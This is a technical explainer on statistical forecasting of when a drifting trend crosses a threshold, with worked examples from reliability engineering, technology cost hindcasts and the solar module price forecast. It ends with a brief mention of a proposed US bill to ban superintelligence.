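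| Independent developers | Median (years) | 5% to 95% range (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.9 to 20.5 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 4.4 to 14.0 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 3.8 to 9.4 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 3.4 to 7.5 |

With more developers, the first crossing comes earlier and its date is less uncertain. The late end of the range moves most, because a late first crossing requires every developer to be late. One developer has a 5.6% chance of taking more than 20 years, but the chance that all five do is less than one in a million. The early end moves much less, because very early crossings are extremely rare. Each extra developer moves the date less than the one before, and even with a thousand developers, the median time to the first crossing would be 2.7 years.

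The gain depends on the developers being similarly far from the threshold. A rival whose price must fall to a ninth of its present level has less than a 1% chance of reaching the threshold within ten years, so adding that rival hardly changes the forecast.

The result also depends on the shocks being independent. Developers often buy the same components, borrow from the same lenders and learn from the same published research. If all their shocks are shared, their prices move together and cross the threshold at the same time. Ten developers then give the same distribution of dates as one, with a median of 10.0 years and a range of 4.9 to 20.5.

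After five years, the leader of ten independent developers is on average 0.52 ahead of the group's mean on the logarithmic scale. If half the variance of each developer's shocks is shared, that lead falls to 0.36, and the standard deviation of the group's mean position rises from 0.11 to 0.25 because shared shocks don't cancel out. Slepian's inequality, a theorem about correlated normal variables, implies that greater correlation between the developers never makes the first crossing more likely by any given date. A forecaster who treats ten developers with the same suppliers as ten independent attempts will expect the first crossing too early.

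## What makes very late crossings likely?

Heavy tails in crossing times come mostly from a drift that the forecaster doesn't know, or one that changes. If the forecaster knows the drift, ordinary shocks almost never delay a crossing by many decades. In the running example, where the logarithm of a price falls by 0.10 a year with a volatility of 0.15, the chance that the price takes more than 100 years to fall to a third of its starting value is less than one in 40 million. If the forecaster has instead estimated the drift from five years of prices, the chance is nearly 8%.

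### A drift estimated from a short record

The usual estimate of the drift, m, is the total change over the record divided by the number of years, n, so it depends only on the first and last prices. Its standard error is s = σ/√n, so halving s takes a record four times as long. Collecting prices monthly instead of yearly would improve the estimate of the volatility but not of the drift.

If the forecaster has no other evidence about the drift, a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s describes what they know about it. With five years of data and m = 0.10, s is 0.067, and the true drift has a 7% chance of being zero or negative. With 33 years, s is 0.026 and the chance is under 0.01%. These figures assume that the forecaster knows the volatility. If they must estimate it from the same five yearly changes, the 7% rises to about 10%.

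To find the distribution of dates, it helps to write the inverse Gaussian density as a/t multiplied by the normal density of the position at a, which has mean μt and variance σ²t. Averaging over the possible drifts changes only the second factor. The position at time t is still normal, but it now has mean mt and variance σ²t + s²t², so the density of the crossing date becomes:

f(t) = a/√(2πt³(σ² + s²t)) × exp(−(a − mt)²/(2t(σ² + s²t)))

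Aalen and Gjessing (2001), in *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate*, give this density for σ = 1 and point out that it falls like 1/t² at late dates. This is because the price crosses later than some distant time t only if its drift is positive but no faster than about a/t. The chance of a drift in that narrow band is about a/t times p₀, the density of the drift's distribution at zero, so the chance of a crossing later than t falls only like 1/t.

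With a tail of this kind, the mean date is infinite because each tenfold stretch of time, such as the years from 100 to 1,000 or from 1,000 to 10,000, adds about the same amount to the mean. That amount is about five years with five years of data and about nine days with 33 years of data. The mean is still infinite with 33 years of data, but this doesn't matter for planning a purchase.

With five years of data, the probability that the price never crosses the threshold is 5.2%. This is slightly less than the 7% probability that the drift isn't positive, because a price drifting away from the threshold may still reach it by chance.

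| Years of data | Chance of never crossing | 5th percentile (years) | 95th percentile (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2% | 4.0 | none |
| 10 | 1.1% | 4.3 | 48 |
| 20 | 0.07% | 4.6 | 30 |
| 33 | 0.002% | 4.7 | 25 |
| Drift known | 0 | 4.9 | 20.5 |

The first row has no 95th percentile because the price has less than a 95% chance of ever crossing. The median is 10.0 years in every row, so readers who see only the median can't tell how much data the forecast is based on.

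### Distant thresholds

When the drift is known, the relative spread of crossing times shrinks as the threshold moves away, because good and bad shocks average out. An error in the estimated drift pushes the forecast the same way every year, so its contribution to the variance of the position after t years grows as t², while the contribution of the shocks grows as t. The two contributions are equal when t = n, the length of the record in years, and the drift error contributes more than the shocks in any longer forecast.

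Dividing the standard deviation of the position at the expected date a/m by the drift m converts it to years, as before. The relative spread is then:

relative spread ≈ √(σ²/(am) + s²/m²)

The first term vanishes for distant thresholds and the second stays, so the spread settles at s/m.

| Price must fall to | Drift known | 33 years of data | 5 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| a half | 57% | 63% | 88% |
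| a third | 45% | 52% | 81% |
| a tenth | 31% | 41% | 74% |
| a hundredth | 22% | 34% | 71% |
| limit for distant thresholds | 0% | 26% | 67% |

These figures leave out the far tail of the distribution, which makes the true standard deviation infinite. Having to estimate the drift makes the range of crossing times much wider, even with a long record. For a fall to a hundredth, the 5% to 95% range is 31 to 64 years if the forecaster knows the drift, and 28 to 89 years if they have estimated it from 33 years of data.

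### Fieller's interval

A forecaster may prefer to give a confidence interval for a/μ, the time the trend alone would take to reach the threshold. If the distance a is known exactly, dividing it by each end of the interval for the drift μ gives the interval for a/μ. With 33 years of data, the 95% interval for the drift is 0.049 to 0.151 a year, which gives 7.3 to 22.5 years. An interval for the actual crossing time would be wider, because it must also allow for future shocks.

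With five years of data, the interval for the drift runs from −0.031 to 0.231. The positive drifts put the crossing at least 4.7 years ahead, with no upper limit. The negative drifts put it more than 35 years in the past, because a price that has been falling would have been at three times its present level back then. The confidence set therefore includes every date except those between about 35 years ago and 4.7 years from now.

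Edgar Fieller worked out the general case, in which the numerator is also uncertain, for example because the present distance to the threshold is measured with error. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) describes three forms that Fieller's confidence set can take: a bounded interval, everything except a bounded interval, or every number. For a crossing date, the set can contain every number only if the distance and the drift might both be zero.

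An unbounded answer follows from the data, not from a failure of the method. According to *Ratios* (2007), a guide to confidence limits, the interval is bounded only if the denominator differs significantly from zero. The guide reports a theorem that any method that never gives unbounded limits can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large margin. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting about two standard errors is such a method. For the price with five years of data, it gives 11.0 ± 14.4 years, or from 3.4 years ago to 25.4 years ahead. A drift of 0.03 is well inside the interval for the drift, but it would put the date 37 years ahead, outside that range.

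### Machines that wear at different rates

Reliability engineers also use this density, because machines from one production line wear at different rates and so the drift varies from unit to unit. In *Reliability assessment model for multiple stress factors accelerated degradation test*, Huang, Tang and Feng (2025) assume that each unit's wear follows Brownian motion, with a drift drawn from a normal distribution, and that the unit fails when its wear first reaches a threshold. In the tests they model, engineers expose products to more heat, humidity or voltage than in normal use, so that wear shows sooner, and then extrapolate to normal conditions.

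In *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis*, Chen and Li (2026) follow most of the literature in assuming that the starting level, the wear rate and the measurement error are normally distributed. They model the fluctuations over time as Brownian motion, which they prefer to models where wear can only increase because it can also describe readings that go down.

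Engineers with a fleet of machines can tell these sources apart by how variance across the machines grows with age. If wear is steady on average, differences in the wear rate add variance in proportion to the square of age. Fluctuations add variance in proportion to age, and measurement error adds the same amount at every age. A forecaster with a single price series can't make this comparison because it has only one drift.

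Even with many units, the spread of the drift is hard to estimate when investigators see only the crossing times. Steingroever, Wabersich and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Modeling across-trial variability in the Wald drift rate parameter*, model reaction time as the time that accumulating evidence takes to reach a decision threshold. They simulated 30 participants with 120 trials each and accurately recovered every parameter they had put in except the variance of the drift. Aalen and Gjessing had similar trouble when they fitted the density to the survival times of 193 patients with throat cancer. Their estimates imply that the disease was drifting away from death in about 8% of patients. But the standard error of the drift's variance was larger than the estimate, so the data don't establish that the patients' drifts differed at all.

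A normal distribution of wear rates also implies that some machines have negative rates, meaning they become less worn over time. Huang and colleagues handle this by assuming that the average rate is far larger than its spread, and they derive a finite mean lifetime. Strictly, the mean is infinite however small the spread. Their formula gives a finite value because it counts negative drifts as negative lifetimes, which cancel the very long positive ones. This doesn't matter under their assumption, but for the price with five years of data, the formula would give a mean of 12.3 years and no indication of the tail of very late crossings.

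Steingroever and colleagues allow only positive drifts, using either a normal distribution cut off at zero or a gamma distribution. Both remove the chance of never crossing, but they differ in how likely they make very late crossings. The cut-off normal still gives drifts just above zero enough probability to keep the mean date infinite. A gamma distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the five-year example makes such drifts rare enough that the mean date is 20 years. Five years of prices give almost no information about the distribution's shape near zero, so the mean date in this example depends mainly on which distribution the forecaster assumes.

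Once a machine is in service, engineers can replace the fleet's average with the machine's own record. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Structural Online Damage Identification and Dynamic Reliability Prediction Method*, do this for a simulated truss, inferring the stiffness of its rods from acceleration readings. If wear rates in the fleet have mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀, and a unit has worn by x in time t, the updated estimate of its drift is:

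(s₀²x + σ²m₀)/(s₀²t + σ²)

With σ = 0.15 and s₀ = 0.05, after nine years the unit's own record and the fleet's average have equal weight in the estimate of its wear rate. If the fleet wears by 0.10 a year and this unit has worn by only 0.05 a year, the estimate is 0.075 a year. *Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling of Noisy Gamma Processes* (2024) finds that failure time can be predicted much more precisely for a unit already under test than for a new one, because the unit's own rate replaces the population average.

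### A drift that wanders

So far the drift has been a fixed number, even if nobody knows it. It may also change. In *Remaining Useful Life Prediction Method for Stochastic Degrading Devices Considering Predictive Maintenance*, the wear rate itself follows Brownian motion, λ(t) = λ₀ + κW(t). If q = κ² is the variance that the drift gains each year, the variance of the position after t years is:

σ²t + s²t² + qt³/3

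The last term grows fastest because a change in the drift shifts the position again in every later year. A change at time u has acted for t − u years by time t, and adding up the squares of these effects gives t³/3.

A wandering drift also limits what a forecaster can learn from the past, since old data describe a drift that no longer applies. Suppose the drift of the price typically changes by 0.01 a year, so q is 0.0001. The standard error of the estimated present drift then never falls below √(σκ), or 0.039, however long the record. If the drift were constant, a 15-year record would give the same precision. The table shows the typical error in a price forecast, as a factor (one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale).

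| Years ahead | Constant drift, known | Wandering drift, long record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 2.9 | 20 |

Random changes in the drift have little effect at ten years. After 30 years, there is a 7% chance that the drift has become zero or negative, which is also the chance that a constant drift estimated from five years of data is zero or negative.

A drift that wanders without limit eventually stays favourable for long enough to carry the quantity over any threshold, so the crossing is still certain, but it can take extremely long. If the wandering drift is the only source of randomness, the chance of no crossing by time t eventually falls like t^(−1/4), so cutting that chance by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as long. If something instead keeps pulling the drift back toward a positive average, its fluctuations cancel over long periods and act like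 extra volatility, and very late crossings are exponentially rare again.

### Stalls

Progress can also stop for a while, as when a war cuts off a raw material, but interruptions alone do not make the tail heavy. *First-passage properties of the jump process with a drift. The general case* (Burenev, 2025) studies a quantity that drifts steadily and jumps at random moments. If the jump sizes and the waits between jumps both have light tails, the chance of a late crossing falls exponentially with time, except at one critical drift, where it falls as a power of time.

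If the lengths of stalls have a heavy tail, so does the crossing date, because a single long stall can delay the crossing by many years. Suppose that in each year of progress there is a 5% chance that the price stops moving. Each stall lasts at least a year, and the chance that it lasts longer than x years is x^(−1.5), which makes the average stall three years long. The price needs 11 years of progress on average to fall to a third of its starting level, so it stalls about 0.55 times on average along the way. The chance that one of these stalls lasts more than 50 years is about 0.16%. If stall lengths were exponential with the same average, that chance would be about 3 in 100 million. If the exponent were −1 instead of −1.5, the mean crossing date would be infinite even if the forecaster knew the drift between stalls exactly.

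The exponent is very hard to estimate. A technology's record may contain two or three stalls, all short enough to have ended, and that record fits a light tail about as well as a heavy one.

### Why the wait grows longer

Suppose the chance of no crossing by time t is c/t. Among cases that have not crossed by t, the share that still haven't crossed after a further wait u is t/(t + u). This is one half when u = t, so the median further wait equals the time already waited. After ten years without a crossing it is ten years, and after 50 it is 50. If the forecaster knows the drift of the price, the median further wait is about three years after 30 years without a crossing, and it stays near that level from then on.

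When the drift is estimated from five years of data, the rule applies to prices that will eventually cross. Their median further wait is 22 years after 30 years without a crossing, and about 90 years after 100. The chance that the price will never cross also rises, from 5% at the start to 33% after 30 years and 68% after 100.

Aalen and Gjessing explain this as a selection effect. The individuals most at risk tend to fail first, so the survivors are increasingly the robust ones, and a population's failure rate can drop even while each member's risk is rising. In the same way, a fast-falling price would probably have crossed early, so each year without a crossing makes a slow or negative drift more likely. They also warn that a falling rate doesn't prove individuals differ. Patients who have just had a heart attack start close to the threshold, and those who don't die soon tend to move away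 from it, which lowers the death rate even if all patients are alike.

All this assumes that the forecaster learns only that no crossing has occurred, but someone forecasting a price can usually see the price too. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (2025) bases the distribution of a machine's remaining life on its observed path and updates it as new readings arrive. The table applies the same idea to the price after 30 years without a crossing, when the original forecast used five years of data. In calculating the medians, a price that never crosses is given an infinite waiting time.

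| What the forecaster knows after 30 years | Chance of never crossing | Median further wait (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the price has not crossed | 33% | 63 |
| The price has halved | 3% | 7 |
| The price is back where it started | 18% | 45 |

In the last two rows, the forecaster has 35 years of data on the drift instead of five and also knows how far the price still has to fall. If the price has already halved, it only has to fall to two thirds of its present level to cross the threshold. The distribution of crossing times still has a heavy tail in principle, but the tail contains much less probability.

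Observing the process improves the forecast even when the observations are noisy. *Estimating a Random Walk First-Passage Time from Noisy or Delayed Observations* (Burnashev and Tchamkerten, 2012) considers an observer who knows the drift but sees the process through noise that accumulates over time. If the noise is half as volatile as the process, the best estimate of a distant crossing time has a typical error 45% as large as that of always predicting the expected date, a/μ. If the threshold is far enough away, a single noisy reading taken shortly before the expected date does equally well. With no drift, the average error is infinite even for an observer who has the complete noisy record.

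## How well have drift-based forecasts of technology costs performed?

Random-walk forecasts of technology costs have predicted direction well but dates only roughly. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested them on the cost records of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the model predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. They forecast that solar panel prices would cross a threshold around 2024, and prices in Europe crossed it in 2023 or 2024. The forecast's margin of error was about eight years either way, so the close match was partly luck.

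### The hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 series, chosen mainly by availability, covering chemicals, energy, computer hardware, household goods, food and DNA sequencing. Many of the chemical series stop around 1970 because they come from a book published in 1972. They then kept the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The logarithm of cost fell by 0.02 a year for milk in the United States, 0.10 for solar panels, 0.50 for transistors and 0.84 for DNA sequencing.

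For each series, they made forecasts as if from every possible past year. They estimated the drift from the five most recent annual changes, projected it up to 20 years ahead, and compared the resulting 6,391 hindcasts with the actual costs. They used only five years of data so that short series could yield many forecasts. Longer windows, up to 16 years, reduced the errors by about as much as one would expect if each technology's drift were constant.

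The 6,391 hindcasts are not independent. A jump in a technology's cost in 1985 affects every forecast for that technology that spans 1985, and long series contribute far more forecasts than short ones. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond used their model to simulate sets of 53 series, made the same hindcasts on each set, and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range. They also repeated the analysis on a random half of the technologies and found that errors grew with the forecast horizon in the same way.

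### The error formula

Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from m annual changes and projects it τ years ahead. If shocks are independent, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost is:

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which affects every year of the forecast. The table gives both terms in units of σ².

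| Years ahead | Future shocks | Drift error, 5 years of data | Drift error, 33 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 3 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 12 |

With a volatility of 0.15, a forecast of cost 20 years ahead is typically off by a factor of 4.5 when made from five years of data and by a factor of 2.3 when made from 33 years.

The forecaster also has to estimate the volatility. To compare technologies, Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the volatility estimated from the same five changes. Five changes sometimes give an estimate that is much too low, which makes the scaled error very large. Having to estimate the volatility multiplies the expected squared scaled error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five years of data and 1.07 for 33. The scaled errors should therefore follow Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the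 normal. Scaled errors from all technologies and horizons should follow one distribution, so a forecaster can use the record of many technologies to judge the likely error for one.

### Shocks that carry over

The real errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but independent shocks gave squared errors that were too small by about a factor of two. Farmer and Lafond got a good match by letting part of each shock carry over into the following year:

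change in year t = μ + v(t) + 0.63 × v(t − 1)

Here v(t) is the new shock in year t. A shock of 0.10 moves the logarithm of the cost by 0.10 in its first year and by another 0.063 in the next. Consecutive changes therefore have a correlation of 0.45, and a year of unusually fast cost decline tends to follow another. Each shock moves the logarithm of the cost by 1.63 times its original size in total, so squared forecast errors at long horizons are about 1.9 times as large as they would be if the changes were independent and had the same year-to-year volatility.

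Farmer and Lafond chose a parameter value of 0.63 because it matched the forecast errors. Their direct estimates from the individual series averaged about 0.25, which their tests rejected as too low to explain the errors. Part of the carry-over probably arises because many of the yearly figures are averages over the year, and averaging a random walk creates a correlation of about 0.25 between consecutive changes even when the underlying shocks are independent. That correlation corresponds to a parameter of about 0.27, which could account for the direct estimates but not for 0.63.

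Changes in the drift could explain some of the rest. Farmer and Lafond mention several clear breaks in trend in their data, which they did not model separately, and a break causes forecast errors much like those from a run of correlated shocks. They could not establish whether their model is correctly specified, because most of the series are too short. The figure of 0.63 is therefore best treated as an allowance for the past errors of such forecasts, whatever their cause. A single parameter matched the errors at nearly all horizons from one to 20 years, which was not guaranteed.

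At long horizons, costs also fell slightly more slowly than forecast. This bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead. There was some evidence of it at longer horizons, but from fewer technologies. For a threshold more than a decade away, the bias would make the forecast date somewhat too early.

Technologies that improve quickly also tend to be more volatile. Across the 53 series, volatility is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the annual fall in log cost. This limits how much a fast trend helps to date a crossing. Under the earlier formulas for a known drift and independent shocks, a technology with a drift of 0.05 a year takes 46 years on average to reach a tenth of its starting cost, with a standard deviation of 8 years. One with a drift of 0.50 a year takes 4.6 years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 years. The faster technology's standard deviation is smaller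 in years but larger as a share of the average wait, at 37% compared with 17%.

### The 13 series left out

The 13 series that Farmer and Lafond dropped include crude oil, petrol, corn, cane sugar, gas-fired power, Brazilian ethanol and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity was rising, with an estimated drift of 0.13 a year. Most of the others had falling costs, but too slowly or erratically to distinguish the trend from chance.

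Leaving out technologies that failed the test for improvement makes sense in a study of how fast improving technologies improve, but it means the hindcasts can't test forecasts of whether a technology will improve at all. Farmer and Lafond selected the series using the whole record, including years that were still in the future for most of the hindcasts. A forecaster working at the time would not have known which technologies would pass. If a cost fell for five years and then rose for fifteen, the forecaster would have projected a continued fall and been badly wrong, but the series would probably have failed the test and been excluded from the results.

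The claim that a trend is certain to cross a threshold depends on the drift being positive. All 53 technologies had an estimated drift in the right direction because the sample excluded those with no clear improvement. These made up 13 of the original 66, or about one in five. That share is not a reliable base rate for technologies in general. Some of the 13 may have been improving slowly, since several have only about ten years of data, and people may be more likely to collect cost records for technologies that are getting cheaper. But the share is far from zero, so a newly chosen technology may not belong with the 53, even if it looks promising.

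Trends can also reverse after decades. According to Farmer and Lafond, the cost of building coal plants in the United States fell for much of the twentieth century but began to rise around 1980. Expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. The price of coal has fluctuated by about a factor of three over 150 years with no clear trend.

### The solar forecast

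Adjusted for inflation, the cost of solar modules, the panels without their mountings or wiring, fell from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013. From 33 years of data, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of 0.10 a year and a volatility of 0.15, the same values as in the earlier price example. They then forecast when solar would become cheaper than a hypothetical competitor whose cost was a third of solar's in 2013 and had no trend. The chance that solar is cheaper reaches 50% in about 2024. The table gives the chances for other years, calculated from their formula.

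| Year | Competitor's cost fixed | Competitor as volatile as solar |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10% | 18% |
| 2020 | 25% | 31% |
| 2024 | 50% | 50% |
| 2030 | 72% | 66% |
| 2040 | 87% | 79% |

These are the chances that solar is cheaper in the given year, not that it has been cheaper at some point by then.

If the competitor's cost is fixed, the chance that solar is cheaper eventually rises to 99.7%. The forecast therefore makes the direction nearly certain, provided the drift stays constant, but it still gives a 13% chance that solar is more expensive in 2040. By 2024, the standard deviation of the forecast is 0.77 on the logarithmic scale, equal to nearly eight years of drift.

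Farmer and Lafond also gave a probability of about 5% that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. If the drift were known and the shocks independent, the probability would be 0.3%. Allowing for error in the estimated drift raises it to 1.3%, and also allowing shocks to carry over from one year to the next raises it to 5%.

### What happened to solar prices

For 2024, the formula implies a median price of $0.27 per watt in 2013 dollars and a two-standard-deviation range of $0.06 to $1.28. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), gives the prices of several types of module sold in Europe. The table converts two of them to 2013 dollars, using the roughly 36% rise in the general US price level between 2013 and 2025. Bifacial modules, which collect light on both sides, had 68% of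 the market in 2025.

| Price per watt, 2013 dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast median | $0.30 | $0.27 | $0.25 |
| Bifacial modules | $0.30 | $0.21 | $0.20 |
| High-efficiency modules | $0.27 | $0.15 | $0.11 |

High-efficiency modules cost about a third of the 2013 price, or $0.27, in 2023, and bifacial modules fell below that level in 2024. Both 2024 prices were below the forecast median but within one standard deviation of it. Bifacial modules would have to become about four times as expensive as they were in 2025 to match the 2013 price in 2030. The same formula, restarted from the 2025 price, gives this a probability far below 1%.

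The forecast succeeded, but the test was not demanding. The top of the range for 2024 is 22 times the bottom, and even a price 50% higher than in 2013 would have fallen inside it. The test also covers only one outcome, for a technology that had already improved for decades. The result is much stronger evidence for the claim that solar would keep getting cheaper than for the choice of 2024 over, say, 2019 or 2029.

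The crossing date also depends on the price series. The 2013 starting price comes from market research firms, while IRENA's figures are wholesale benchmarks for Europe. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2026) joins three sources to cover 1975 to 2024 and uses the European benchmarks from 2010 onward. Cheaper types of module passed the threshold earlier than bifacial ones. By early 2026, the cheapest type in IRENA's data cost $0.07 per watt, or about $0.05 in 2013 dollars. That price is just inside the forecast's two-standard-deviation range for 2026.

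Prices also differ between countries. In September 2026, modules cost about $0.11 per watt in China and $0.30 in the United States (Fazal, *Solar Panel Prices 2026*, 2026). On 4 December, the US introduced a minimum import price of $0.38 plus a 15% tariff. Joule Post's *US Solar Module Price Floor Hits US$0.38 per Watt* (2026) reports that new US orders were by then mostly at $0.40 or more. The threshold, a third of the 2013 price, is about $0.38 in 2026 dollars, so the US price has risen back above it after falling below. A buyer who planned to buy in December therefore missed the lower price available to those who signed long-term contracts in September.

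Some of the recent fall in prices may not last even without tariffs. Dardour and colleagues report that overcapacity and competition pushed Chinese manufacturers to sell modules close to or below production cost, and that prices began to rise in early 2026. A price can cross a threshold because manufacturers are selling at a loss, before production costs have fallen enough to keep it there.

Cheaper modules also don't reduce the cost of solar electricity in proportion. Across the markets IRENA compared in 2025, an average of about 64% of a solar plant's cost went to mounting, wiring, installation and other items apart from modules and inverters. The average cost of electricity from new large solar plants was $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, 89% lower than in 2010 but no lower than in 2023. Farmer and Lafond expected solar to overtake its real competitors within 10 to 20 years. By 2025, more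 than 90% of new large renewable projects (solar, wind and others) produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative.

### Forecasts from cumulative production

The main alternative to a trend over time is the *experience curve*, or Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. The drift then depends on how fast that total grows. If it doubles at equal intervals, the cost falls at a steady rate, and the experience curve gives the same forecast as a constant drift.

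Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2018), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, derived error ranges for experience curves and tested them with hindcasts that also used five years of data. They gave the experience curve the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would not have, but it still did only slightly better than the trend over time. The two methods' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between them is little evidence that either is right.

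To turn an experience curve into a crossing date, a forecaster also has to predict production. Dardour and colleagues estimate that the installed cost of solar plants falls by about 34% worldwide with each doubling of capacity. At that rate, the cost falls to a third after 2.6 doublings, which would take about seven years if capacity doubled every two and a half years and 13 years if it doubled every five. The estimated fall per doubling ranges from 15% in Brazil to 49% in Europe. IRENA's central projection is that the global cost will fall by 39% from 2025 to 2030 but only another 14% by 2035. On the logarithmic scale, the drift drops from 0.10 a year to 0.03, which would greatly delay the crossing of any threshold not reached by 2030.

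Production is harder to extrapolate than cost. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond projected that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if its share kept growing as it had since 1983. They gave no error range and warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth. According to the think tank Ember, solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024. Generating electricity uses only about 40% of the world's energy, so solar is almost certain not to reach 20% by 2027.

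### Comparisons with experts and energy models

In 2021, Jing Meng, Rupert Way and two colleagues compared forecasts from trends and experience curves with expert forecasts, using the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The statistical models' ranges contained the actual cost more often than the experts' did, and their medians were closer to it. But nearly all the forecasts, by models and experts, underestimated progress. Farmer and Lafond had found that forecasts slightly overestimated progress at long horizons, in data that included many chemicals from the 1950s and 1960s. Correcting new forecasts for the average bias of old ones could therefore make them worse.

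Large models of the energy system did worse on solar. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), Way and three colleagues examined 2,905 projections from such models for the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year and never exceeded 6%, while the actual fall was about 15%. Continuing the 10% annual decline in module prices would have been closer than any of these projections, though it would still have put crossing dates too late.

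*Forecasting Technological Progress*, Lafond's 2025 review of a decade of this research at Oxford, lists three more studies in progress. One is about forecasting renewable energy costs for individual countries. The other two are about whether technologies are spreading faster than they used to and how predictably they spread. Country forecasts would help buyers in the United States, where a solar module costs far more than in China. Better forecasts of how technologies spread would help anyone using an experience curve to predict when a technology will reach a given cost.

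## What can keep a rising trend from ever reaching the threshold?

A rising trend may never reach a threshold if growth levels off below it, something ends the process first, or the threshold moves away. The proof that positive drift makes a crossing certain assumes that none of these happens, but even steady past growth is little evidence that they won't.

### A ceiling below the threshold

The *logistic curve* is the standard model of growth toward a ceiling. The growth rate starts near r and shrinks as the quantity x approaches the ceiling K:

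growth rate = r(1 − x/K)

A curve that starts at x₀ crosses a threshold S below the ceiling at time:

t = (1/r) × ln[S(K − x₀) / (x₀(K − S))]

The crossing time grows without bound as the threshold S approaches the curve's upper limit K. If S is above K, the curve never reaches S, and *A Bertalanffy-Richards growth model perturbed by a time-dependent pattern* (Di Crescenzo, Paraggio and Torres-Ruiz, 2024) sets the crossing time to infinity.

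Early on, a logistic curve is almost identical to an exponential one. At 5% of its ceiling, it is only 5% below the exponential curve it started along, and the same holds for any other percentage. Suppose a quantity has been doubling every year and the threshold is 100 times its present level.

| Ceiling, as a multiple of the present level | Present shortfall from the exponential | Years until the crossing |
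|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.8 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 7.6 |
| 110 | 0.9% | 10.1 |
| 20 | 5% | never |

Ordinary noise would hide all of these shortfalls. With a volatility of 0.15, a typical shock moves the quantity by about 15% in a year, while the lowest ceiling in the table has cut the past year's growth only from 100% to 95%. Over a ten-year record, that ceiling has lowered the average logarithmic growth by 0.005 a year, which is about a tenth of the estimated drift's standard error of 0.047.

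The slowdown becomes obvious about four years later, when the quantity is at half its ceiling and has grown by only 50% in the past year. Even then, one slow year is weak evidence of a ceiling, because a trend with the same volatility and no ceiling has about a one-in-four chance of at least one year that slow in any ten-year period.

Some ceilings are even harder to detect in advance. Di Crescenzo and colleagues use a more general curve, which replaces x/K in the growth rate with (x/K)^(1/q). Setting q to 1 gives the logistic curve. If q is 0.1, a quantity halfway to its ceiling is still growing at 99.9% of its original rate, so its trend looks straight on a logarithmic scale until shortly before growth stops. If q is very large, growth slows steadily from the beginning, so a forecaster is much more likely to notice. Early data that follow a straight line on this scale can rule out this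 last kind of ceiling but not the others.

In a random version of the model, the ceiling applies to the average path, and upward shocks can carry a single path above it. The martingale argument limits the chance of ever reaching a threshold five times the ceiling to at most one in five.

Ceilings can also rise. Di Crescenzo and colleagues applied their model to oil production in France and considered what happens if a government responds to low output by supporting new exploration. The extra growth raises the ceiling and speeds up the approach. A forecaster who treats the first levelling-off as final may therefore wrongly conclude that the threshold is out of reach. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that extrapolating a trend cannot predict plateaus or breakthroughs.

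### An event that ends the process

In the running example, the logarithm of a price falls by 0.10 a year with a volatility of 0.15, and it is certain to reach a third of its present level. Suppose now that a regulator may ban the product for good, with a constant hazard h of 2% a year. The chance of no ban by time t is exp(−ht). Averaging this over the possible crossing dates gives:

P(the crossing comes first) = E[exp(−hT)]

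This is the Laplace transform that earlier gave the present value of a payment, with the hazard in place of the interest rate. The chance of a crossing drops from 100% to 81%. If the price must fall to a ninth, twice as far on the logarithmic scale, it has to get through two such stages without a ban, and the chance drops to 65%.

| Yearly hazard | Fall to a third | Fall to a ninth | Fall to a hundredth |
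|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 80% | 63% |
| 2% | 81% | 65% | 41% |
| 5% | 59% | 35% | 11% |

The hazard has little effect on the dates of the crossings that do happen. With a 2% hazard, prices that reach a third do so after 10.5 years on average instead of 11.0.

Forecasters rarely know the hazard. If it is equally likely to be 0% or 4%, the chance of a fall to a hundredth is 59%, compared with 41% for a known hazard of 2%. The chance of crossing a very distant threshold then approaches 50%, the probability that the hazard is zero.

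A lasting legal ban could be a stopping event for AI. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw *superintelligence* (AI far more capable than people) and systems with certain precursor traits. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill had not become law.

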